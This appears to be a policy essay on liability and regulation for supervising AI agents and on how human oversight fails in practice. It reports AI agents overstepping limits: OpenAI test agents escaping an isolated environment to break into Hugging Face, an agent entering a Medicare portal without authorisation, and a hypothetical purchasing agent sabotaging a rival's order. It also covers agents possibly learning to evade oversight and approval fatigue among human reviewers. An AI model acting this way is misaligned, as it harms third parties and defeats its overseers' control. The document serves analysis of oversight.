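Negligence can reward supervision more than strict liability does. A strictly liable firm pays for every failure, so supervisors save it only the cost of the failures they catch. Under negligence, a firm that took reasonable care owes nothing, even for the failures its supervisors miss. In the earlier example, supervisors catch half of an expected harm of 50 a year. Under strict liability they save the firm only 25, which is less than the 30 it gains by dropping them. Under negligence they could save it the whole 50, so it would keep them.

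This requires courts to regard human supervision as part of reasonable care and to make the firm with no supervisors pay for all its failures. If victims must instead prove that a supervisor would have caught the error, the firm pays for only half of the harm. The saving is then 25 again, so the firm drops its supervisors.

### False promises and break-ins

Consumer protection law applies to businesses that deceive people or treat them unfairly, so a deployer's exposure depends partly on what it claims about its agent and what the agent tells customers. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case on a related claim, negligent misrepresentation. The airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected this and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. A firm could pay many such awards for less than it would cost to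 have someone check every answer.

A public authority can sue on behalf of many people at once. Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in its own courts. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), the states accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe even though its design endangered children and other vulnerable people. Supervision lowers a firm's exposure to such claims if it makes the firm's assurances true, but the firm could also lower its exposure by giving fewer assurances.

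In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the attorney general to prioritise enforcing that act, along with the laws on wire fraud and identity fraud, against anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expressly covers "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" that someone then uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* notes that the order creates no new crimes. The order also gives private victims no new right to sue.

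This should worry people who use agents to commit crimes more than it worries careless deployers. If an agent breaks into a system without being told to, prosecutors may struggle to prove that its deployer had the necessary intent. A supervisor who notices the break-in can stop it, but a firm that then lets the agent continue is acting knowingly. A firm that doesn't supervise its agent may find it easier to deny intent, although courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

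### A purchasing agent without approvals

Suppose a retailer lets an agent buy stock without anyone's approval. When heaters are scarce before winter, the agent exploits a flaw in a wholesaler's ordering system to cancel a small company's order and take the heaters for the retailer. Nobody told it to do this. The small company loses 50,000 euros or dollars in profit.

Or suppose the agent buys cheap heaters directly from a foreign factory that nobody has vetted. One is defective, catches fire in a customer's home and badly burns a visitor, whose losses come to 200,000.

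| Loss | Place | What the retailer would owe | What the agent's developer would owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's lost profit of 50,000 | France | Probably all of it, if the company proves fault | Probably nothing |
| | Germany | Possibly nothing | Probably nothing |
| | California | Probably nothing to the company, but perhaps the wholesaler's costs and a small state penalty | Probably nothing |
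| Visitor's losses of 200,000 | Any EU country | All of it | Probably nothing |
| | California | All of it | Probably nothing |

The small company has to rely on national law. The EU's rules on AI don't help it, because buying stock isn't a high-risk use and the agent made no decision about an individual. The Product Liability Directive doesn't help either, because the claimant is a company that has lost only money. French law generally requires anyone whose fault causes a loss to compensate for it, even if the loss is purely financial. German law makes it much harder to recover such a loss from someone who was merely careless.

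The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that by late October, Parliament's centrist groups were split over whether to bring such rules back.

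In California, negligence law usually doesn't cover purely financial losses unless the parties have a special relationship. The state's Unfair Competition Law lets private claimants recover what a business took from them, but not damages. The wholesaler has a better claim because the agent interfered with its computers, and computer-crime statutes allow some civil lawsuits. However, the wholesaler might have to prove intent.

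The burned visitor has a much stronger claim. A retailer that imports a defective product into the EU is liable for the harm it causes, even if the retailer was not at fault. In California, retailers are strictly liable for injuries caused by defective goods they sell, even when the injured person is a bystander. The retailer could try to recover what it pays the visitor from the factory. To claim from the agent's developer, the visitor would have to show that something was wrong with the agent as well as the heater, and that the problem with the agent caused the fire.

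A human buyer asked to approve the order might have refused to use an unvetted factory, which would have prevented the fire, but approval would have been no defence once the fire happened. In the other case, the buyer would probably have seen only a request to purchase 400 heaters and had no reason to refuse, so a technical limit on what the agent could do in the wholesaler's system would have been more useful. In France, however, a sensible approval process would still have helped the retailer argue that it was not at fault.

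In this example, the retailer could bear anywhere from none to all of the harm. The law is weakest on financial losses to other businesses, which agents doing office work could easily cause. It is stronger on injuries, but only for victims who discover what happened, can prove it and think it worth suing. If only half of them recovered their losses, the retailer's share would be 0.5, which is low enough for a race in the two-firm model.

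### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over an incident in July. Hundreds of agents that the company was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer of the agents.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It says the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to the state, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has refused to give details of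 all the incidents. If the number is right, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that a further escape was unforeseeable.

California makes two legal claims. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it argues partly that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests. A company that had made no such promises would be harder to sue on that ground. The other claim is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning it affects a community or a considerable number of people. That claim doesn't depend on what the company promised, so it could matter more for other firms.

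OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company took misalignment seriously and had made an extensive and transparent effort to address it, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that this included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening safeguards. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Sharing the problem with other labs isn't much of a legal defence, but it is consistent with a race in which no company wants to slow down alone.

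IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is very little for OpenAI. Counting each allegedly misled customer as a violation would produce a far larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

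The most important remedy may be a court order. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to implement monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Such an order would require supervision regardless of what OpenAI's competitors did. But no court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law, and The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), published a week after the filing, mentions no further step in the case.

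### Whether existing law fits agents

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue that the EU AI Act is a poor fit even for the agents it covers. They begin with an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and once offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blazer. A later version did better at Anthropic, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it gave away a PlayStation, ordered live fish and lost more than $1,000.

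The trouble came from a long series of decisions and from customers who learned to exploit them, rather than from a single faulty output that a test before release would have caught. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue that the Act relies on three assumptions that agents undermine: that a system has a clear boundary when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each company involved has a clearly defined role. The Act's performance measures, such as accuracy and robustness, are therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will carry out its task reliably.

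Responsibility is also hard to divide. One company may build the model, another may build the agent and a third may deploy it, and each knows things the others don't. The Act relies heavily on developers to pass information along, but this may not be enough for a deployer to supervise an agent properly. Enforcement is split between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, and this division could delay action when an agent starts doing harm.

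Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt want regulators to pay more attention to how agents behave in use, and less to the model or system as a separate object. They argue that occasional inspections leave regulators without the tools to oversee agents and intervene when necessary. Monitoring agents in use would address a real weakness of inspections, since a deployer can remove a check the day after one. It would also be expensive, and they acknowledge that governments already struggle to pay for the necessary expertise.

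In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini and colleagues are less pessimistic about the Act. They argue that it already addresses the main risks in principle, although the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026. Their most serious objection concerns agents whose behaviour changes after release, for example because they build up memories. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace those changes. A deployer then couldn't lawfully use that agent, however many supervisors it hired.

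Most of their advice is for developers. A developer should first list everything its agent can do, the data and systems it can reach, and the people it might affect. It should then limit the agent's permissions through controls outside the AI model, so that the agent can't give itself more access. They also warn that an agent trained by reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, may learn to evade oversight. Limiting permissions would have helped the retailer in the example above, because an agent without permission to change other customers' orders could not have cancelled one so easily.

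Government agencies are a harder case because legal immunity often protects American public bodies and officials from paying for the harm they cause. O'Keefe and colleagues regard liability as a weak safeguard there. They propose that anyone deploying an agent in a high-stakes government role should first have to show that it will refuse to break the law, even on its principal's orders. This would protect the public from some of the worst things an agent could do, but an agency could still leave a law-abiding agent unsupervised.

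## How competition delays and weakens the rules

Lawmakers can change the law while the race is under way, so it isn't the fixed limit that the optimistic argument relies on. Competition could either weaken or strengthen regulation. In the two-firm example, the firms had reason to lobby against a common rule when they paid for very little of the damage, but would have welcomed one when they paid for somewhat more.

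Competition to adopt less-supervised agents could weaken regulation in four ways. Companies can lobby for looser rules or move to places that already have them. Governments may loosen rules because they fear losing investment to other countries. Once agents have spread, supervisors may concede that nobody can carry out the checks they used to require.

### Europe postpones its oversight duties

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include human oversight, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

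According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules were delayed because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready in time, and keeping the original date would have raised firms' costs too much. The preamble doesn't give competition as a reason.

Politicians have linked the amendment of the EU's AI Act to competitiveness. *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the European Union's press release on the final vote, quotes the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna calling the amending law "another decisive step towards a more competitive European Union". It traces the amendment to a 2024 request by EU leaders to act on two reports, one of them Mario Draghi's on European competitiveness. Chatham House also sees industry pressure and fear of an American backlash behind the EU's change of direction. It reports that the digital industry's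 spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50% in the four years to 2025, to $175 million, though that figure covers all digital policy and doesn't show what the money achieved. The effect of competition was clearer before the Act was final, when France and Germany cited competitiveness and got its requirements for foundation models (large general-purpose models) weakened.

Late standards would have justified some delay even without foreign rivals, because a developer that builds in oversight before it knows the standard may have to do the work twice. But they don't explain everything in the amendment. The Act had required every developer and deployer to ensure that its staff were sufficiently "AI literate". These firms now only have to take measures to support literacy, because lawmakers accepted that the old duty was too burdensome, particularly for smaller firms. The people who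 operate an agent often supervise it too, so this change could directly affect the quality of supervision.

The same law added a ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes of real people, but the ban has nothing to do with supervising agents.

For a deployer, the delay is worth money. The retailer in the earlier example could save €1 million a year by removing the people who oversee its recruitment agent. It now has another 16 months in which it can't be fined under the Act's oversight duties, worth about €1.3 million. (The GDPR still applies if the agent decides by itself whom to reject.)

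Developers also have a reason to launch before December 2027, when the new requirements for high-risk systems take effect. If a developer lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before then, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This exemption may not last long for many agents, because they change so often.

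### Washington against the states

In the United States, most laws written specifically for AI come from the states, and the federal government has repeatedly tried to override them, which lawyers call preemption. The table draws mainly on two 2026 reports from Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*.

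| Date | Federal move | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, in the budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Preemption in the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws and withholds some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones | No court ruling by late November 2026 |
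| 12 February 2026 | A White House letter opposes an AI safety bill in Utah | The bill died in the state Senate |
| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission seeks comment on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws like Colorado's | Still a proposal in late November |
| 23 July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar some new state duties on developers of the largest models | Not passed; one sponsor now wants stricter state laws to survive |

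President Trump justified the executive order by saying that companies couldn't be expected to get "50 Approvals" and that AI would otherwise be "destroyed in its infancy", according to Route Fifty's *Trump plans to sign order preempting state AI laws* (2025). A supporter quoted in Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws* (2025) also cited international competition, saying the order would help secure "America's AI dominance for generations to come".

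The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, but it shows that industry is asking for fewer rules partly so that firms will adopt AI sooner.

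Some arguments for a national standard have nothing to do with a race. At a debate on 1 December 2026, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said that inconsistent requirements fall hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A national standard could also be strict. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

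Congress has not passed any of this, but federal pressure may still have changed state law. Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt with bias in systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at school, so it affected deployers as well as developers. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. The state replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled and before its main duties had taken effect. The privacy group EPIC says the replacement, which relies on notices, removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The timing suggests the lawsuits had some influence, although Colorado's legislators had their own doubts about the original.

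A Utah House committee approved an AI safety bill without dissent that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House then called the bill "unfixable". Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, has since beaten a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and plans to reintroduce the bill.

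The FRONTIER Act would affect human supervision less than the dispute over it suggests. It would limit what states can require of developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but states could still make rules for deployers and users. Even the original version would have let a state require a hospital to have a person approve its AI agent's prescriptions.

### Can firms escape strict rules by moving?

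There is little hard evidence of deployers moving to avoid supervision rules. Tesla comes closest to an example. It removed the safety monitors from its robotaxis in Texas but kept human drivers in California, where the law demanded more. But Tesla didn't leave California, and most deployers are also tied to a place. A hospital, for instance, can't move its patients to another state. Schruers warns that services may withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult, but this is an industry group's prediction.

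Developers and data centres can move more easily, which gives governments a reason to worry about investment. Britain still has no AI act. In November 2026, Burnham put international principles on human control ahead of a dedicated British bill. He justified those principles by the risk that AI could outpace human control, not by competitiveness. Chatham House, however, says the British government pledged to regulate AI and then concentrated on securing American investment and bringing its business environment closer to that of the US. If this interpretation is right, it helps explain why a government so worried about AI has not legislated at home.

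Large markets can also make strict rules spread. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) explains that the EU applies its AI rules to foreign companies that want to sell there, so an American developer can't avoid them by staying in America. The developer may then find that building one product for the whole world is cheaper than making a separate version for Europe, and other governments may copy the law. This is called the Brussels effect. Chatham House thinks it has "yet to materialize" in AI, because many countries that might have copied the EU have chosen softer rules or closer ties with the US or China.

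Even if the effect does appear, it will probably spread the tools for supervising agents more than the staff who use them. Suppose a developer adds a stop button and detailed logs to its recruitment agent because European law requires them. Including the same features in the version it sells in Texas costs almost nothing. But an employer with offices in Paris and Houston must pay separately for staff to watch the agent in each place, and European law doesn't require it to hire them in Houston for decisions about Texans.

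### When supervisors stop requiring a check

Banks have long had to test the statistical models they rely on, usually by having people other than a model's builders check how it works. American bank regulators explain how in guidance on "model risk". In 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators amended this guidance to clarify that it "does not apply to generative or agentic AI", according to Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop*.

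Shaping Tomorrow, a forecasting service, attributes the change to the difficulty of validating such systems and doesn't mention competition as a reason. The exclusion doesn't free banks from supervising agents. One of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, still wants "human oversight embedded in workflows", and all three are preparing to ask the industry how to manage the risks of AI models. For now, a bank has less specific guidance on an agent than on an ordinary credit-scoring formula.

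At Bank of England roundtables, firms said traditional validation "wouldn't be sustainable" as agents spread, and that agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. They asked for more testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes instead. These were the firms' views, not the Bank's, and firms have an interest in cheaper checks.

Suppose a bank's agent makes 600 payments an hour and a person needs two minutes to check each one. The bank would need 20 people checking at all times. If it checked only the largest 5% of payments, it would need one. A regulator could require all 20 checkers while only a few banks used agents, but would find this much harder once every bank had built its business around them. Competition might therefore weaken the rule by speeding up adoption, even if no one lobbied against it.

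Checking outcomes can work as well as checking steps when mistakes show up quickly. A bank soon learns about a payment that goes to the wrong account, so it can correct the agent within days. But a bad lending decision may take years to show up as a default, and by then the agent may have made thousands more. If a regulator stops checking the steps behind decisions like these, it may have little else to rely on until the harm has occurred.

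Other financial regulators have become stricter. In April 2026, after reviewing banks, insurers and pension funds, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority warned that it would act against firms that failed to control AI risks. Bloomberg Government's *Australia Regulator Threatens Enforcement for Poor AI Controls* (2026) reports that the review found weak information security and too much reliance on outside AI suppliers. The warning mainly concerned cybersecurity, but it shows that regulators don't always relax their demands when firms adopt AI quickly.

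### What 272 experts expect from competition

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

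For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. One risk was "competitive dynamics", in which AI developers or states race to develop and deploy AI in ways that make them more likely to release unsafe systems.

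Assuming organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5. This tied with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks as the highest score for any risk. They put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). Their estimate fell to about 7%, one of the largest drops in the study, if organisations and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

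Many specialists therefore think that races are dangerous and that ordinary policy could make them much less so. The percentages deserve less weight. The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the experts' average opinion, not about how often catastrophes happen. Some experts had nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Specialists also tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Each expert rated only risks within their own expertise. When all of them chose their three main concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices.

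The study also can't show that competition weakens laws on human oversight. Its definition of competition covers races between developers and between states, but doesn't specifically cover employers or banks that deploy agents. Saeri and colleagues do argue that competitive pressure tempts developers to press governments for weaker regulation, so the two groups the experts hold most responsible for safety could both do less to ensure it. This is their interpretation, which the experts didn't rate.

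### Australia after the Medicare breach

At the end of 2025, Australia appeared to be loosening its rules to attract investment. Its National AI Plan dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI and relied on existing law instead, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. Inside Story reports that by July 2026, some members of the governing Labor party wanted to minimise regulation and offer legal exemptions to attract leading AI companies.

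In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it learned of this only in August and found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI told the government in September, through a low-level public email inbox, and that the breach broke no current law.

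The government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on AI companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or don't report incidents quickly. The government will also consider a new crime of "failure to prevent", for companies that take no reasonable steps to prevent harm done by their models.

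The breach was only one reason for the plans. In July, before the public knew about it, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had argued that Australia should set terms for AI companies, and the government had proposed national AI standards. But the breach seems to have made the plans much tougher. Fear of losing investment remains. HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* notes that the government still wants AI companies to build data centres in Australia, and that threatening to jail their executives might deter them.

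OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. They acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary. The two-firm model predicts such support from firms in a prisoner's dilemma. If only one company reports its failures, it looks worse than its rivals, but requiring every company to report removes that disadvantage. Reporting is also a small burden compared with supervising agents, so the firms' support for a reporting law doesn't mean that they would support a supervision law.

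The planned law is due in Parliament in 2027, and the measures announced so far are aimed mainly at companies that develop AI. They would cover OpenAI, which ran its own agent, but may not require much of an Australian hospital or bank that stops supervising an agent it has bought. From 10 December 2026, a new rule for organisations that use AI will require their privacy policies to disclose automated decisions that could significantly affect people, according to the OAIC, the country's privacy regulator, but an organisation can comply by stating that nobody checks those decisions.

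### Rules on paper and rules in force

By December 2026, governments had promised more human oversight than they required. The EU's oversight duties are the most important example, because they are already law but won't bind deployers for at least another year. Italy's new crime of omitting mandatory oversight is already in force but may have little effect until then. Australia's plans are not yet a bill. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though CCIA had asked for a veto, so lobbying doesn't always succeed.

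The duties in force for deployers changed little over 2025 and 2026, and the strongest new duties were postponed. Europe relaxed the AI literacy duty. California stopped companies from blaming an AI system's autonomy for the harm it causes, which makes it a little riskier to leave an agent unsupervised there. Neither change specifies how many people must watch an agent or what they must check.

Both the EU and Colorado changed their rules before the main duties took effect. This may be when a rule is easiest to weaken, since firms can still avoid the cost of complying and nobody has yet seen the rule prevent harm. Competition was openly part of the political debate in Brussels and Washington. Its influence elsewhere is harder to establish, and in finance the problem of checking agents quickly might have arisen without competition.

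The political direction may be changing. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. They expect states may act faster than Congress. But the main American bills, like Australia's plans, mostly set duties for developers. A deployer deciding today whether to keep its supervisors has to weigh a saving it is sure of against duties that may start late or be weaker than lawmakers first wrote them.

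## How oversight can satisfy the law and still fail

An oversight rule can be strict and take effect on time, yet protect nobody if the person it puts in charge can't catch a serious error. Suppose a recruitment agency in France uses an AI agent to screen job applicants. The agent makes 240 recommendations a day, and one employee reviews them all. She has the competence, training and authority that the EU AI Act will require, and her screen has a stop button, but even if she works eight hours without a break, she has only two minutes for each applicant.

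The agency could probably show an inspector most of what the Act asks for. The inspector might object that nobody can judge an application properly in two minutes, but the Act doesn't set a minimum review time or a share of errors that a reviewer must catch. The technical standard on human oversight might fill this gap, but it was still a working draft in early 2026, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law*.

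Mitchell and colleagues argue that this kind of oversight tends to get worse with time. An agent produces more than a person can read and keeps asking for approval. Approving becomes a habit, the person's own skills fade, and errors get through. This account draws partly on studies of people working with AI agents and partly on decades of research on autopilots and other older machines.

### More than a person can read

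Data & Society gives the example of Magentic-One, a system of five agents that divide up a task. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. To answer, the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read them.

Checking only the answer is quicker, but it can miss a bad method. In a computational biology laboratory that Data & Society's researchers observed, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result passed the laboratory's check. The team found the mistake only when they looked at the agent's method. With a less typical fly, the same shortcut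 would have given a wrong answer.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who used coding agents at work, most of them with at least seven years' programming experience. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran. One said that following every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast". They put more effort into planning the task beforehand and reviewing the result afterwards, and they got through the review with four shortcuts:

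- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had then done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that he or she had not known a month earlier.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Some developers were also much more careful with work that mattered, and one read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system. But a plan doesn't help if the agent departs from it, and tests reveal only the faults somebody thought to test for. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, and longer ones would leave them with more to review.

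### When approving becomes a habit

Many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. After repeated requests, users pay less attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Some users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, turn off all the requests, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

Users who keep approval requests turned on approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so that figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

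In a test that Anthropic ran, testers had 1,053 chances to block a dangerous command and did so 143 times (13.6%), according to the software site Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue. But the testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even when they were fresh, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Some may not have recognised the danger, and testers may also be less careful than people whose own files are at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the data to justify replacing most of these approvals with an AI check.

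People relied too much on machines long before AI agents existed. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots followed faulty prompts or overlooked problems that the automated system had missed. Error rates were around 55%, even when the pilots could check information that would have revealed the problem. The studies support the general idea of automation bias, but they don't show how often someone supervising a coding agent will make the same mistake.

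Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals could change the agent. If a developer counts approvals as successes and trains on them, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. The researchers describe this feedback loop as possible but don't show that it has happened.

### Checks that miss the fault

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice an agent's mistakes when nothing warns them. The 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two it had a fault that automatic checks revealed, and in the remaining two it had a fault that the checks missed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

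In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero.

| How far participants got with silent faults | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic checks | 65 |
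| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults by other routes, for a total of 28, or 39%. An inspector who looked only at activity logs would have seen extra checking in 92% of the tasks. Asking participants how sure they were would not have helped much either, because they rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the fault in place.

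These participants had unusually good reason to be suspicious, because four of the six tasks contained a fault. At work, where faults are rarer, people might check less. But at least one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have paid more attention to a serious one.

An obvious failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a task with a visible fault, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. It fits Data & Society's warning that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, and the Wharton argument that vigilance costs more as errors become rarer.

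### Do overseers lose their skills?

In the same experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the groups of beginners and advanced programmers were small. Experience with AI agents was not associated with better results. Programming skill may therefore matter more for oversight than experience with using agents.

This matters because using an agent could erode the skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in 1983 as an "irony of automation". A machine takes over the routine work that keeps operators skilled, and leaves them to handle the rare emergencies that demand the most skill. The World Economic Forum article raises the same concern about a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI. The lawyer may eventually lose the ability to notice what a contract has left out.

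There is much less evidence that people who supervise agents lose their skills than that they approve actions out of habit. One of 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said, "my coding skills are getting rusty". Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but those people were not supervising agents. To measure this loss of skill properly, researchers would have to test the same overseers repeatedly over several years.

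Overseeing an agent is harder than using a search engine because the user has to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way, rather than judge a document. Mitchell and colleagues make this point in reply to people who think users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. This difference doesn't show how much skill people will lose.

Overseers can also improve. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of silent faults they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the gain. Reviewers at work would find it harder to improve this way, because often nobody knows which errors they missed.

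### The liability sponge

Suppose the recruitment agency's AI agent slightly underrates applicants with foreign qualifications. The bias is visible only across thousands of recommendations, but the reviewer sees one application at a time. When a rejected applicant eventually exposes it, the agency's records show that the reviewer, who was trained and had authority to override the agent, approved every decision. Nobody in her position could have seen the problem, but she appears to have failed at her job.

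A human overseer who takes the blame for something she could not have prevented has become a "liability sponge". Elish (2019) studied accidents involving automated systems and found that blame shifted from the automation to the nearest human operators, who had limited knowledge or control. Elish called this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense, as MIT Technology Review explains.

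A sponge doesn't necessarily save the deployer money, because employers generally have to pay for harm their employees negligently cause at work. But it can protect the reputations of the deployer and the developer by making harm from a badly designed system look like one person's mistake. It may also help with an insurance claim, as in the example of the AI note-taker.

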